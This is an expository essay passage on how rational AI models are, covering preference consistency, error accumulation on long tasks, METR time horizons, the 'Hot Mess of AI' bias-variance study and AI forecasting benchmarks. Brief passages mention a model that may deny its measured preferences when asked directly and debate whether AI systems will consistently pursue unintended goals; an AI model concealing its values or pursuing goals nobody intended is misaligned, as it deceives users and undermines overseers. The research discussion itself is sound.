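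One of several objections readers raised to the essay was that perfect rationality is uncomputable, so no AI could be fully rational, whether or not it learned by imitation. Ideals such as AIXI are uncomputable, but the objection doesn't address the essay's more specific claim about brittleness.

Another reader argued that the claim doesn't apply to systems trained mainly by reinforcement learning. The essay acknowledges that later stages of training may make a difference, but describes them as minor compared with pretraining. Developers have since used reinforcement learning much more heavily, as in Khatri and colleagues' experiments, and it rewards correct answers even when people are unlikely to write them. This weakens the essay's argument as it applies to tasks such as mathematics. Reinforcement learning does less to make a model choose consistently between kayaks and horses, because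 those choices have no correct answers to reward.

A third objection is that predicting text can require more than copying the reasoning in it. When a text gives a result without the working, the model has to find the result another way. Tao and Barkeshli's networks, for example, learned to predict pseudo-random numbers from the numbers alone. The essay's author replied that irrational failures may become rarer as models improve, but might not disappear before AI reaches human-level ability. The evidence on preferences fits this claim better than the stronger one in the essay's title.

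### Consistent but wrong

Consistency is only part of rationality. Andrews points out that a model that satisfies every axiom acts on some beliefs and some utility function, but "both could be terrible". For example, an agent might be convinced that the coin from the first section lands tails 90% of the time, when it lands heads 70% of the time. Its probabilities add up to 1, so nobody can build a Dutch book against it. But it always guesses tails and is right only 30% of the time, which is worse than probability matching. An ideally rational agent would also have to learn from the tosses, and none of the preference tests measures this.

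Consistent agents can also have different preferences. Buchanan and Foster's estimates imply that Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters would choose a portfolio with a 10% expected return and a 30% standard deviation over one with a 6% expected return and a 10% standard deviation, while Ministral 3 would choose the second. Each choice maximizes a utility function, and no test of consistency can determine which one suits a particular investor.

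Consistent preferences can still be bad. Mazeika and colleagues used GPT-4o's choices between saving different numbers of lives to calculate that it valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States. They note that the model may deny this preference when asked directly. Making GPT-4o more consistent without changing these values would only make it apply them more reliably.

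## Long tasks, where small errors accumulate

The preference tests consisted of separate choices, but most useful work takes many steps, and a mistake in any one can spoil the result. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right may therefore fail most long tasks, and a small gain in per-step accuracy can let it finish much longer tasks.

### The step-error model

Suppose an agent succeeds at each step with probability p, independently of the other steps, and a single mistake ruins the task. It then completes n steps with probability pⁿ. To find the length at which it succeeds with probability s, set pⁿ = s and take logarithms, which gives

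n = ln s / ln p

| Success per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. When errors are rare, halving the error rate doubles the length. An agent that improved from 99% to 99.5% and then to 99.75% would gain half a percentage point and then only a quarter, but its 50% length would double both times, from 69 steps to 138 and then 277. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk and drew a pessimistic conclusion, with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". ("Autoregressive" models write one token at a time, each based on the text so far.)

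The assumption that every mistake is final doesn't hold when an agent can check its work. Suppose an agent with p = 0.99 notices and repairs 90% of its mistakes before they do any damage. The chance of an unrepaired mistake per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the 50% length rises from 69 steps to 693. A programming agent can often find and fix its mistakes by running its code and reading the error messages, but an agent that has emailed the wrong person can't take the email back.

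An early mistake may also make later ones more likely, and the agent then fails sooner than its accuracy on the first step suggests. If a few hard steps cause most of the failures, the number of steps in a task matters less than whether it includes a hard one.

### A running total

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge, to test how length alone affects a model's performance. The model receives a list that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of many common words. In each turn it gets one word, looks up its number and adds that number to a running total. An ideally rational agent would never make a mistake, and neither would a program of a few lines, so every error comes from the model's limited computation or its training.

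One study tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, without letting them write out their reasoning. All but the smallest model in each family got the first step right almost every time. Larger models lasted for many more turns, but even the best, Qwen3 32B, had a correct total less than half the time within 15 turns. The success rate per turn started close to 100% and fell as the task went on, though a constant rate of about 95.5% would have given the same result.

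Sinha and colleagues looked for the cause of the decline in accuracy by editing the record of the model's earlier answers. When they made all of those answers correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so the length of the text lowers accuracy by itself. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more wrong answers. They call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text will continue a text full of errors with more errors.

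Increasing model size helped with only one of these problems. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the record was correct, but wrong answers in the record still made them worse. Earlier mistakes didn't affect Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Deleting the earlier turns also helped models that didn't reason, but telling them to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem.

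In another test, models had to add many numbers in a single turn. The table gives the longest sum that each model got right at least 80% of the time.

| Model | Numbers added |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, no written reasoning | 6 at most |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |

If every step carried the same risk, GPT-5 would have made about one mistake per 10,000 steps and Claude Sonnet 4 about one per 1,900. These models are from 2025, so the ranking is dated, but written reasoning has a very large effect. The task is also simpler than real work. It has only one correct plan, and a model that makes a mistake and then fixes it gets no credit.

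### How problem size grows with model size

Sinha and colleagues saw no sign that the gains from larger models were shrinking, but they had at most four sizes from any one family. In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) measured the relationship for five models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek had made these by training smaller models on the output of its R1 model. The test problems involved adding n numbers, checking whether n brackets are properly nested, checking whether a string of n binary digits contains an even number of ones, and picking out the number at a given position in a list. There were 100 problems for each value of n, which ranged from 2 to 500.

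The chance of a correct answer fell roughly exponentially with the size of the problem:

P(n) = P_∞ + (P₀ − P_∞) × e^(−n/ν)

P₀ is the success rate for the smallest problems, and P_∞ is the rate for very large ones, for example 50% if the model guesses between two answers. The scale ν shows how large a problem the model can handle. Apart from P_∞, this is the step-error model again, with an error risk of about 1/ν per item. For addition, ν rose from 26 in the smallest model to 364 in the largest, so the error risk per number fell from about 3.7% to 0.27%.

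Across the five models, ν grew as N^0.69, where N is the number of parameters and the plausible range for the exponent is 0.53 to 0.85. Doubling the parameters therefore let a model manage sums about 1.6 times as long. The best estimates of the exponent for the other tasks were also between 0 and 1. Laber and colleagues call this diminishing returns, since each added parameter contributes less than the one before. But the formula sets no upper limit on ν, and the risk per number falls much faster than the parameter term in the Chinchilla formula for training loss, which shrinks only as N^−0.34.

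Larger models didn't write shorter solutions, so each of their answers took more computation. The models also differed in more than size, because DeepSeek built the 70-billion-parameter model on Llama and the other four on Qwen. An agent of any size could avoid most of these errors by using a calculator.

Exponential decline seems common in controlled tests. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) covers 10,664 runs by nine models, and a curve of the form pⁿ fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, strong models stayed nearly perfect up to a certain task length and then failed abruptly.

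### METR's time horizons

Real tasks don't come with a count of steps. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems, uses the time a skilled person needs instead. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, an agent attempts each task in a collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity problems, usually six times. METR then fits a curve to its success rates:

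P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human working time, β sets how steeply success falls as t grows, and h is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that the agent should complete in half of its attempts. The horizon measures difficulty in human working time, and the agent is usually several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes.

According to Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, had one of about 3 hours. In February 2026, METR added GPT-5.2 at about 6 hours and Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, whose horizon was roughly 16 hours according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

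The latest figures are very uncertain, with a confidence interval for Opus 4.6 that runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR (2026) introduced a collection of 228 tasks in January, but only 31 take people 8 hours or longer. Once an agent solves many of the longest tasks, there are too few failures to show at what task length its success rate falls. METR therefore warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

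People have completed most of these tasks from the same instructions, so the information needed to solve them is available. An ideally rational agent should score close to 100% on the tasks that aren't faulty. AI agents' failures must therefore come mainly from training, limited computation or the program that runs the model.

Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that the horizon doesn't measure reliability. Under the step-error model, the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time is 1/69 of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, so a 12-hour horizon at 50% would become about 10 minutes at 99%. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

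The horizon also depends on the type of work. METR (2026) found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight, partly because models perceive the screen poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about 2 minutes. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that very few of METR's tasks punish mistakes, which METR acknowledges. An agent that recovers well from errors will look better on such tasks than in work where errors can't be undone. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80% horizon on real work inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

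### Does the risk of failure change during a task?

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that agents have a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a human. Under this model, an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task has only a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task. The model fit METR's early data well, and Ord took this as a sign that agents weren't very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. However, METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), reports that transcripts of failed runs showed a marked improvement in models' ability to adapt to mistakes instead of repeating unsuccessful actions.

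If the risk of failure were constant throughout a task, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter. For Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, a factor of nearly 11. Errors in estimating how long tasks take humans may explain part of the gap. METR (2026) calculated that correcting for them might lower the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30% and raise their 80% horizons by about 20%, though both figures are very uncertain. With those corrections, the factor for Opus 4.5 would still be about six.

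By 2026 Ord had concluded that the risk of failure declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that METR's curves can't establish this, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. For example, an agent might have a constant 1% risk of failure per step on half its tasks and a constant 0.1% risk on the other half. It would complete 44 steps 80% of the time and 180 steps, about four times as many, 50% of the time. Among the runs still going, the average risk per step would still fall from 0.55% at the start to about 0.25% after 180 steps, because most runs on the harder tasks would have failed by then.

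Repeated runs can help test whether the risk of failure is constant throughout a task. If it is, the chance that four runs of a task all succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task four times as long. The 50% horizon for four successes in a row should therefore be a quarter of the horizon for a single success. Zhao cites measurements by Merlet Echavarría in which it was shorter by a factor of only about 2.3 or 2.4. Zhao also analyzed five leading models on METR's older tasks and found results inconsistent with a constant or falling average risk, but this finding relies on several assumptions that the data can't confirm. On the newer tasks, the conclusion depends on how METR obtained the human completion times.

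Even without a rising risk, four runs will tend to succeed or fail together if the time a task takes humans is a poor guide to how difficult it is for an agent. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao concludes that researchers need to observe the same task at several lengths, as Sinha and colleagues did with their running total.

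### Consistent and inconsistent errors

An agent can fail a task in the same way every time or in a different way on each attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the balance between the two. They wanted to know whether future AI systems will cause harm by consistently pursuing a goal that nobody intended, or by behaving erratically without pursuing any goal. They ran the same model many times on each question and split its error into two parts:

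error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance measures how widely its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the total variance across all questions divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time and 1 if all of its error comes from scatter. It has no direct connection with preference coherence, which concerns whether choices fit a single ranking.

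The calculation depends on the task. On multiple-choice questions, the error is −ln of the probability the model gives the correct option. The squared bias is the same quantity for the model's average prediction, and the variance is the average KL divergence between that average and the individual predictions. For programming, Hägele and colleagues recorded which tests the model's code passed, and measured error as the average squared distance from passing them all.

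Error-incoherence can rise while a model improves in every respect, as these invented numbers show:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Squared bias | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Variance | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Total error | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Error-incoherence | 33% | 71% |

The larger model makes fewer consistent mistakes and also scatters less. Its error-incoherence is higher only because its bias fell faster than its variance.

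For a single pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence is the pass rate. If a model passes with probability q, its average squared error is 1 − q, the squared bias is (1 − q)² and the variance is q(1 − q). Dividing the variance by the error leaves q. A model that passes a test 99% of the time therefore has an error-incoherence of 99% on it.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks were science and general-knowledge questions, real programming problems, and questions about behaviour relevant to AI safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. The team generally took at least 30 samples per question.

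Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by how long the models reasoned or how many actions they took, and error-incoherence rose with length in every setting. Because models reason longer about harder problems, difficulty could explain this rise. The researchers therefore also compared attempts at the same question, splitting them into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence but nearly the same accuracy.

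This rules out differences in difficulty between questions as the explanation, but it doesn't prove that longer reasoning causes the scatter. On some questions, a short argument may lead to only one or two of the options, while a long one could lead to any of them. Longer attempts would then scatter more because of the question, whichever model answered it. A model may also reason longer on attempts where it is already unsure. Setting a larger reasoning budget, which lets a model think for longer, slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4, so raising the budget had a different effect from the natural variation in length between attempts.

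The effect of model size was mixed. Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group. Error-incoherence fell with size on the easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, a trend the researchers describe as noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate in all groups, but variance fell much more slowly on hard questions.

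They saw a clearer effect of size in an artificial setting. They trained transformers to imitate an optimizer, a program that looks for the lowest point of a function by repeatedly stepping downhill. The function was

f(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀ A (x − b)

which describes a bowl in several dimensions, with its lowest point at b. The matrix A made the bowl 50 times more sharply curved in one direction than in another. During training, the networks saw positions and the correct next steps, written as digits. In the test, each network started from its own previous position, so its errors could accumulate. Larger networks ended closer to the lowest point, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

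### Averaging and voting

The split between bias and variance matters in practice because averaging repeated answers reduces only the variance. If a system averages E independent answers, the variance falls to 1/E of its original value. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this with o4-mini on science questions, using 320 answers to each question and averages of up to 32. For the larger model in the invented example, averaging five answers would cut the variance from 0.05 to 0.01 and the total error from 0.07 to 0.03. Averaging more answers could not bring the error below the squared bias of 0.02, and removing that would take better training or a better method.

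On a long task, correcting each step is worth far more than it seems. Suppose an agent with a 1% error rate attempts every step three times and goes with the majority. If the errors are independent and there are only two possible answers, the majority is wrong with probability

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.0003

and the 50% length rises from 69 steps to about 2,300, for three times the computation. But if a tenth of the mistakes are ones that all three attempts share, the length is only about 560. Consistent mistakes soon become the limit.

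Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting on the running total, unlike written reasoning, only marginally increased the length of task a model could complete. Voting also requires attempts that don't affect one another, so an agent can use it when drafting a reply but usually not when deleting a customer's files. Hägele and colleagues expect other forms of error correction to reduce scatter as well, although they tested only averaging and reasoning budgets.

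### Disputes over the "hot mess"

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, forum user RobertM objects to the word "incoherence", which the original paper used for the share of error due to variance. By that definition, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent although it almost never goes wrong, while a broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent. The objection is sound, and it is even clearer when answers are scored pass or fail, because the incoherence score then rises with the pass rate until the model stops failing.

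RobertM also argues that the evidence on model size mostly points the other way, because error-incoherence stayed level or fell as models got larger in most of the experiments. With Gemma 3, for example, it fell on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. With the artificial optimizer, the small networks were biased because they lacked ability, so their errors are poor evidence about a capable system that pursues the wrong goal.

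The paper's theoretical argument is weaker still. Hägele and colleagues point out that only a vanishingly small share of dynamical systems (systems whose state changes over time by some rule) optimize a fixed goal. RobertM's post answers, in a passage written by Claude Opus 4.5, that the same is true of systems that produce grammatical English. Training doesn't pick systems at random, so the rarity of a kind of system is weak evidence of whether training will produce it.

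Another critic thinks the measure combines three kinds of failure that need different remedies. An agent may lose track of an instruction it read thousands of tokens earlier. It may never look for a fact that a single search would have found, like the models that explored too little in bandit problems. Or it may have all the relevant information and still choose badly because its values are wrong for that situation. To separate these cases, researchers could repeat the instruction just before the decision, then give the agent a way to ask for information, and see which failures remain. The critic expects lost instructions to explain most of the scatter, but this still needs testing. If an agent's values led it to the same bad choice every time, the error would count as bias rather than scatter.

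In a comment on RobertM's post, one of the paper's authors conceded that "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The author also agreed that some of the writing, especially in the accompanying blog post, overstated what the results imply for superintelligence.

In the revised paper, Hägele and colleagues call the measure "error-incoherence", although they still often describe models as "incoherent". They made larger changes to their blog post. They originally wrote that larger models don't reliably become less incoherent "on hard problems", but have removed that restriction. They also call the results "a piece of evidence" about future failures instead of "evidence", describe the link between incoherence and longer reasoning and action as the most robust finding, and add a paragraph on what the method can't measure,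 including hidden goals. The paper's main conclusions have changed much less. In the abstract, they still state that larger models are more incoherent in several settings and predict that AI failures will sometimes resemble industrial accidents. The paper also keeps the argument about dynamical systems.

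## Forecasting world events

Unlike METR's tasks, questions about the future don't come with the information needed to answer them. Nobody can be certain in March who will win an election in November, so even an ideally rational agent has to answer with a probability.

### The Brier score

The usual measure of error for such forecasts is the Brier score, (p − x)², where p is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

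Suppose the available evidence supports a probability of q. The expected score of a forecast p is then

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

For q = 0.7, this gives:

| Forecast p | q(1 − q) | (p − q)² | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

The best possible expected score is 0.21, and a forecaster gets it only by stating exactly 70%.

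The first term is a floor, like the entropy in the formula for a language model's loss. Reasoning more about the same evidence can't lower it, but new evidence can. Suppose a bill has a 70% chance of passing, which puts the floor at 0.21, and a news report about the undecided members is equally likely to raise that chance to 95% or lower it to 45%. The floor becomes 0.0475 at 95% or 0.2475 at 45%, for an average of 0.1475. The report may leave a forecaster less certain, but on average evidence never raises the floor. A better model can therefore improve its score by reasoning better, which brings p closer to q, or by finding more of the relevant facts, which changes q itself.

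### ForecastBench

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a regularly updated set of 1,000 automatically generated questions about events whose outcomes are unknown when the forecasts are due, so no model can have read the answers during training. On 200 of the questions, the paper compared language models with members of the public and with superforecasters, people with exceptionally accurate records in earlier forecasting contests.

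Some of the questions concern data series such as share prices and economic statistics. The others come from forecasting platforms and from prediction markets, where people bet on events and prices serve as probabilities, as in logical induction.

Language models overtook the public first. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the median member of the public fell from second place on ForecastBench to 22nd in the year to October 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* gives the scores of the leading models around that time:

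| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024 | 0.117 |
| Grok 4.20 (preview), tested in October 2025 | 0.102 |
| Superforecasters | about 0.085 |

The institute, which runs ForecastBench, adjusts these scores for question difficulty because the superforecasters and the newest models had answered entirely different questions. The best model's score had improved by 0.015 in a year and was still 0.017 behind the superforecasters' score. If that trend continued, the best model would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

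In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best one, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. The institute tested whether each leading system was as accurate as the superforecasters and found p-values of 0.41 for Cassi's system, about 0.15 for two from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. These values are too high to rule out equal accuracy, but they don't show that the systems are equally accurate.

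The institute now publishes its results as a Brier Index. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define it as

(1 − √Brier score) × 100%

On the index, always answering 50% scores 50%, and perfect foresight scores 100%. When the index was introduced, superforecasters scored 70.6% and the best language models 67.9%. Even an ideally rational forecaster lacks perfect foresight and would score only 54% on events with a probability of 70%, so the 29 points between superforecasters and a perfect score don't measure how much better anyone could do.

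Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the comparison sets improving AI systems against human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but the institute lists the same problem among its own caveats and plans a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

The published index can also mislead anyone who compares scores from different dates. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported scores on market questions of 80.3 for the superforecasters and 75.8 for the best AI system. By August the superforecasters' score was 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's public data, attributes the drop to the index's reference level, which rises when the whole pool of questions gets harder.

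### Forecasting or copying the price

On market questions, forecasters see the market price from ten days before their forecast is due. Dominus calculated what a forecaster would score by simply repeating it:

| Forecaster, market questions only | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Repeating the price | 70.9 |
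| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

ForecastBench's own models got most of their score from the market price and would have done better by copying it. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 were clearly worse than the price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to clearly beating it. But with 527 entries, a few will look good by luck, and after Dominus corrected for this, no entry was demonstrably better than the price.

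This makes it harder to attribute rising scores to better judgement. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, covers 25 rounds of ForecastBench. It reports that leading models added almost no information to a liquid market's price from 2024 to 2026, and that the amount didn't increase with scale. Superforecasters added at least ten times as much, but that result comes from a single round. Systems such as Cassi's combine several models with extensive searches, so they may add information that a single model doesn't.

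### Tournaments between people and bots

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a more direct comparison, in which professional forecasters and bots answer the same questions at the same time and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. From January to April 2026, ten professionals competed with a team of the best bots on 99 questions. In the head-to-head scoring, 0 means equal accuracy and a negative score means the professionals did better. The bots scored −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, compared with −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake its professionals by mid-2027.

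The professionals were more accurate on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

Metaculus also ran 65 simple bots of its own to compare language models under nearly identical conditions. GPT-5.1 scored highest, at 11.3, while the newer GPT-5.2 scored 8.6 and the much older o3 scored 8.5, but their confidence intervals overlapped. For the first time, none of these bots reached the top ten of the whole tournament. The programs that other developers had built around their models now made a noticeable difference. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) argues that effective search is probably the most important part of such a program. The choice of search service seems to matter less, since Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* found no clear difference between eleven setups that used the same model.

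Bots have also entered the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to the public. One bot came 37th of 551 entrants in summer 2025, and another, from the startup Preseen, came third in spring 2026. On 5 September 2026 a bot won for the first time, and others took second and fifth place, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

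The win shows that a cheap bot can compete with good human forecasters on questions that resolve within four months. It doesn't establish that the bot is the best forecaster, because luck has a large effect. Suppose two people forecast 100 independent events that each have a 70% chance of happening. One always says 70% and the other always says 60%. The first is the ideally rational forecaster, but the second will get the better Brier score about 12% of the time. With hundreds of entrants, the winner is likely to be both skilled and lucky.

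The Cup also gives the most points to forecasters who stay close to the truth for longest, which favours bots that can check the news constantly. Its human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with Preseen, compares such placings to exhibition results. The three AI systems in the top five and the near-tie in Metaculus's controlled test are better evidence than the first place alone.

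The same caution applies to trading profits. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. A trader with no skill who made only fair bets would have at most a 1 in 55,000 chance of doing that. His profit would be overwhelming evidence of skill if he had been chosen beforehand, but millions of people use prediction markets, and the ones who make a fortune get the attention.

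### Checking forecasts that nobody can score yet

A forecast about 2028 can't receive a Brier score until 2028, but it can already contradict another forecast. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this into a test. They generated sets of logically related questions, put each question to a model separately and checked the answers against ten rules. Four of them are:

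| Check | What the probabilities must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Consequence | P(A) is at most P(B), if A implies B |
| And/or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) |

For example, a model that assigns a 50% chance to a party winning an election, and a 40% chance to a tax cut if that party wins, should assign a 20% chance to both happening.

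Paleka and colleagues measure how serious a contradiction is by the profit a trader could guarantee from it, which is a graded version of the Dutch book. They treat the model's probabilities as prices that the trader can change. A trader who moves a statement's price from p₀ to p₁ receives ln(p₁/p₀) if the statement turns out true and ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) if it turns out false. A negative amount is a loss.

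Suppose a model gives 50% to "A" and 60% to "not A". The trader moves the prices to about 45% and 55%, which add up to 100%. If A happens, the trader gains

ln(0.45/0.5) + ln(0.45/0.4) ≈ 0.01

and the gain is the same if A doesn't happen. Paleka and colleagues count a guaranteed profit of 0.01 or more as a failed check. Answers of 50% and 51% give a profit of only 0.0001, so small random variation doesn't count. Errors near 0 or 1 cost more. Answers of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by ten points, but they give a profit of about 0.057.

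Paleka and colleagues tested forecasters built on eight models, including GPT-4o, o1-preview and Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. More consistent forecasters tended to have better Brier scores. The correlation was above 0.9 for some consistency checks, such as those on conditional probabilities, but weak for others.

This suggests that stronger models fail fewer checks, but it doesn't isolate the effect of size or age. A model's Brier score also depends on how recent its training data are. Paleka and colleagues excluded forecasters that did worse than always answering 50%, including the simplest one built on the smallest Llama model.

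They then used extra test-time compute to make a forecaster more consistent. Their program gave the forecaster related questions and adjusted its answers until the contradictions disappeared. The forecaster did better on the checks the program targeted, but not on other checks, and its forecasts were no more accurate. In the example above, changing 50% and 60% to 45% and 55% removes the contradiction, but if the evidence supports 90% for A, the new forecast for A is slightly worse.

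Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes an earlier test by the Forecasting Research Institute in which AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The experts consulted for the article expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters.

### How close forecasters are to the floor

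A Brier score combines the floor with the forecaster's error. Nobody can separate the two for a single event, because the event's true probability, q, is never observed. An election happens once, for example, so its result can't show whether 60% or 80% was the better forecast.

Researchers can check a forecaster's calibration over many events, for example by testing whether 70% of the events given a 70% chance happened. An ideally rational forecaster whose model of the world is right would pass this test in the long run, but so would some much worse forecasters. Suppose there were many bills like the one in the example. Someone who ignored the news reports and always said 70% would be perfectly calibrated, with an average score of 0.21. Someone who read the reports and said 95% or 45% would be equally calibrated but have a better average score of 0.1475.

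If one forecaster beats another using the same evidence, the worse one hadn't reached the floor, the lowest error that evidence allows. The superforecasters on ForecastBench had a Brier score of 0.083 on the 57 resolved market questions, compared with 0.100 for the market. If that lead isn't luck, the market price's error was above the floor. Metaculus's best bot scored −4.51 against the professionals alone, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Combining forecasts removed some error, so the single bot probably wasn't at the floor either, although the other bots may have found facts that it missed. These comparisons give only an upper limit on the floor, so they can't show that the best forecaster has reached it.

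Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* considers whether AI will level off near the best human forecasters, because little else is predictable, or go far beyond them. The case for a plateau draws on a 2010 study, coauthored by Daniel Reeves, in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% for sports results and 6% for films' box-office takings.

According to the article, sports leagues try to make results unpredictable by using salary caps and drafts to even out the teams. Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, and lower scores are better. Markets in the study scored about 0.21 on sports, an improvement of only about 0.04. Metaculus's professionals, who mostly answer questions about world affairs, score about 0.12, an improvement of 0.13. Even a perfect forecaster would score 0.21 on events with a 70% chance of happening.

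The article gives about a 70% chance that AI will far surpass the best human forecasters. It estimates possible gains by analogy. For example, if AI improved on top humans by as much as markets improved on simple models, it would score 56 on a rough scale where professionals score 35 and perfect foresight scores 100. Such analogies suggest what size of gain would be unsurprising, but they don't measure the floor.

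Accuracy at different lead times gives more direct evidence. According to Hindustan Times, a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as well as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. So at 300 days, ordinary forecasters were well short of what people could achieve. The size of the superforecasters' error at 300 days doesn't show whether they could have done better too.

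As an event gets closer, new evidence reduces the minimum error that forecasters can achieve. Dominus compared market prices ten days apart on 3,175 questions. The later prices had a Brier score of 0.077, about 9% lower than the earlier prices' 0.084. The same kind of market produced both, so most of the improvement probably came from news. Chaos limits how far ahead weather can be predicted, and scientists can estimate that limit from the equations of the atmosphere. Politics has no such equations, so nobody can calculate the limit for an election.

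### The Fragile Families Challenge

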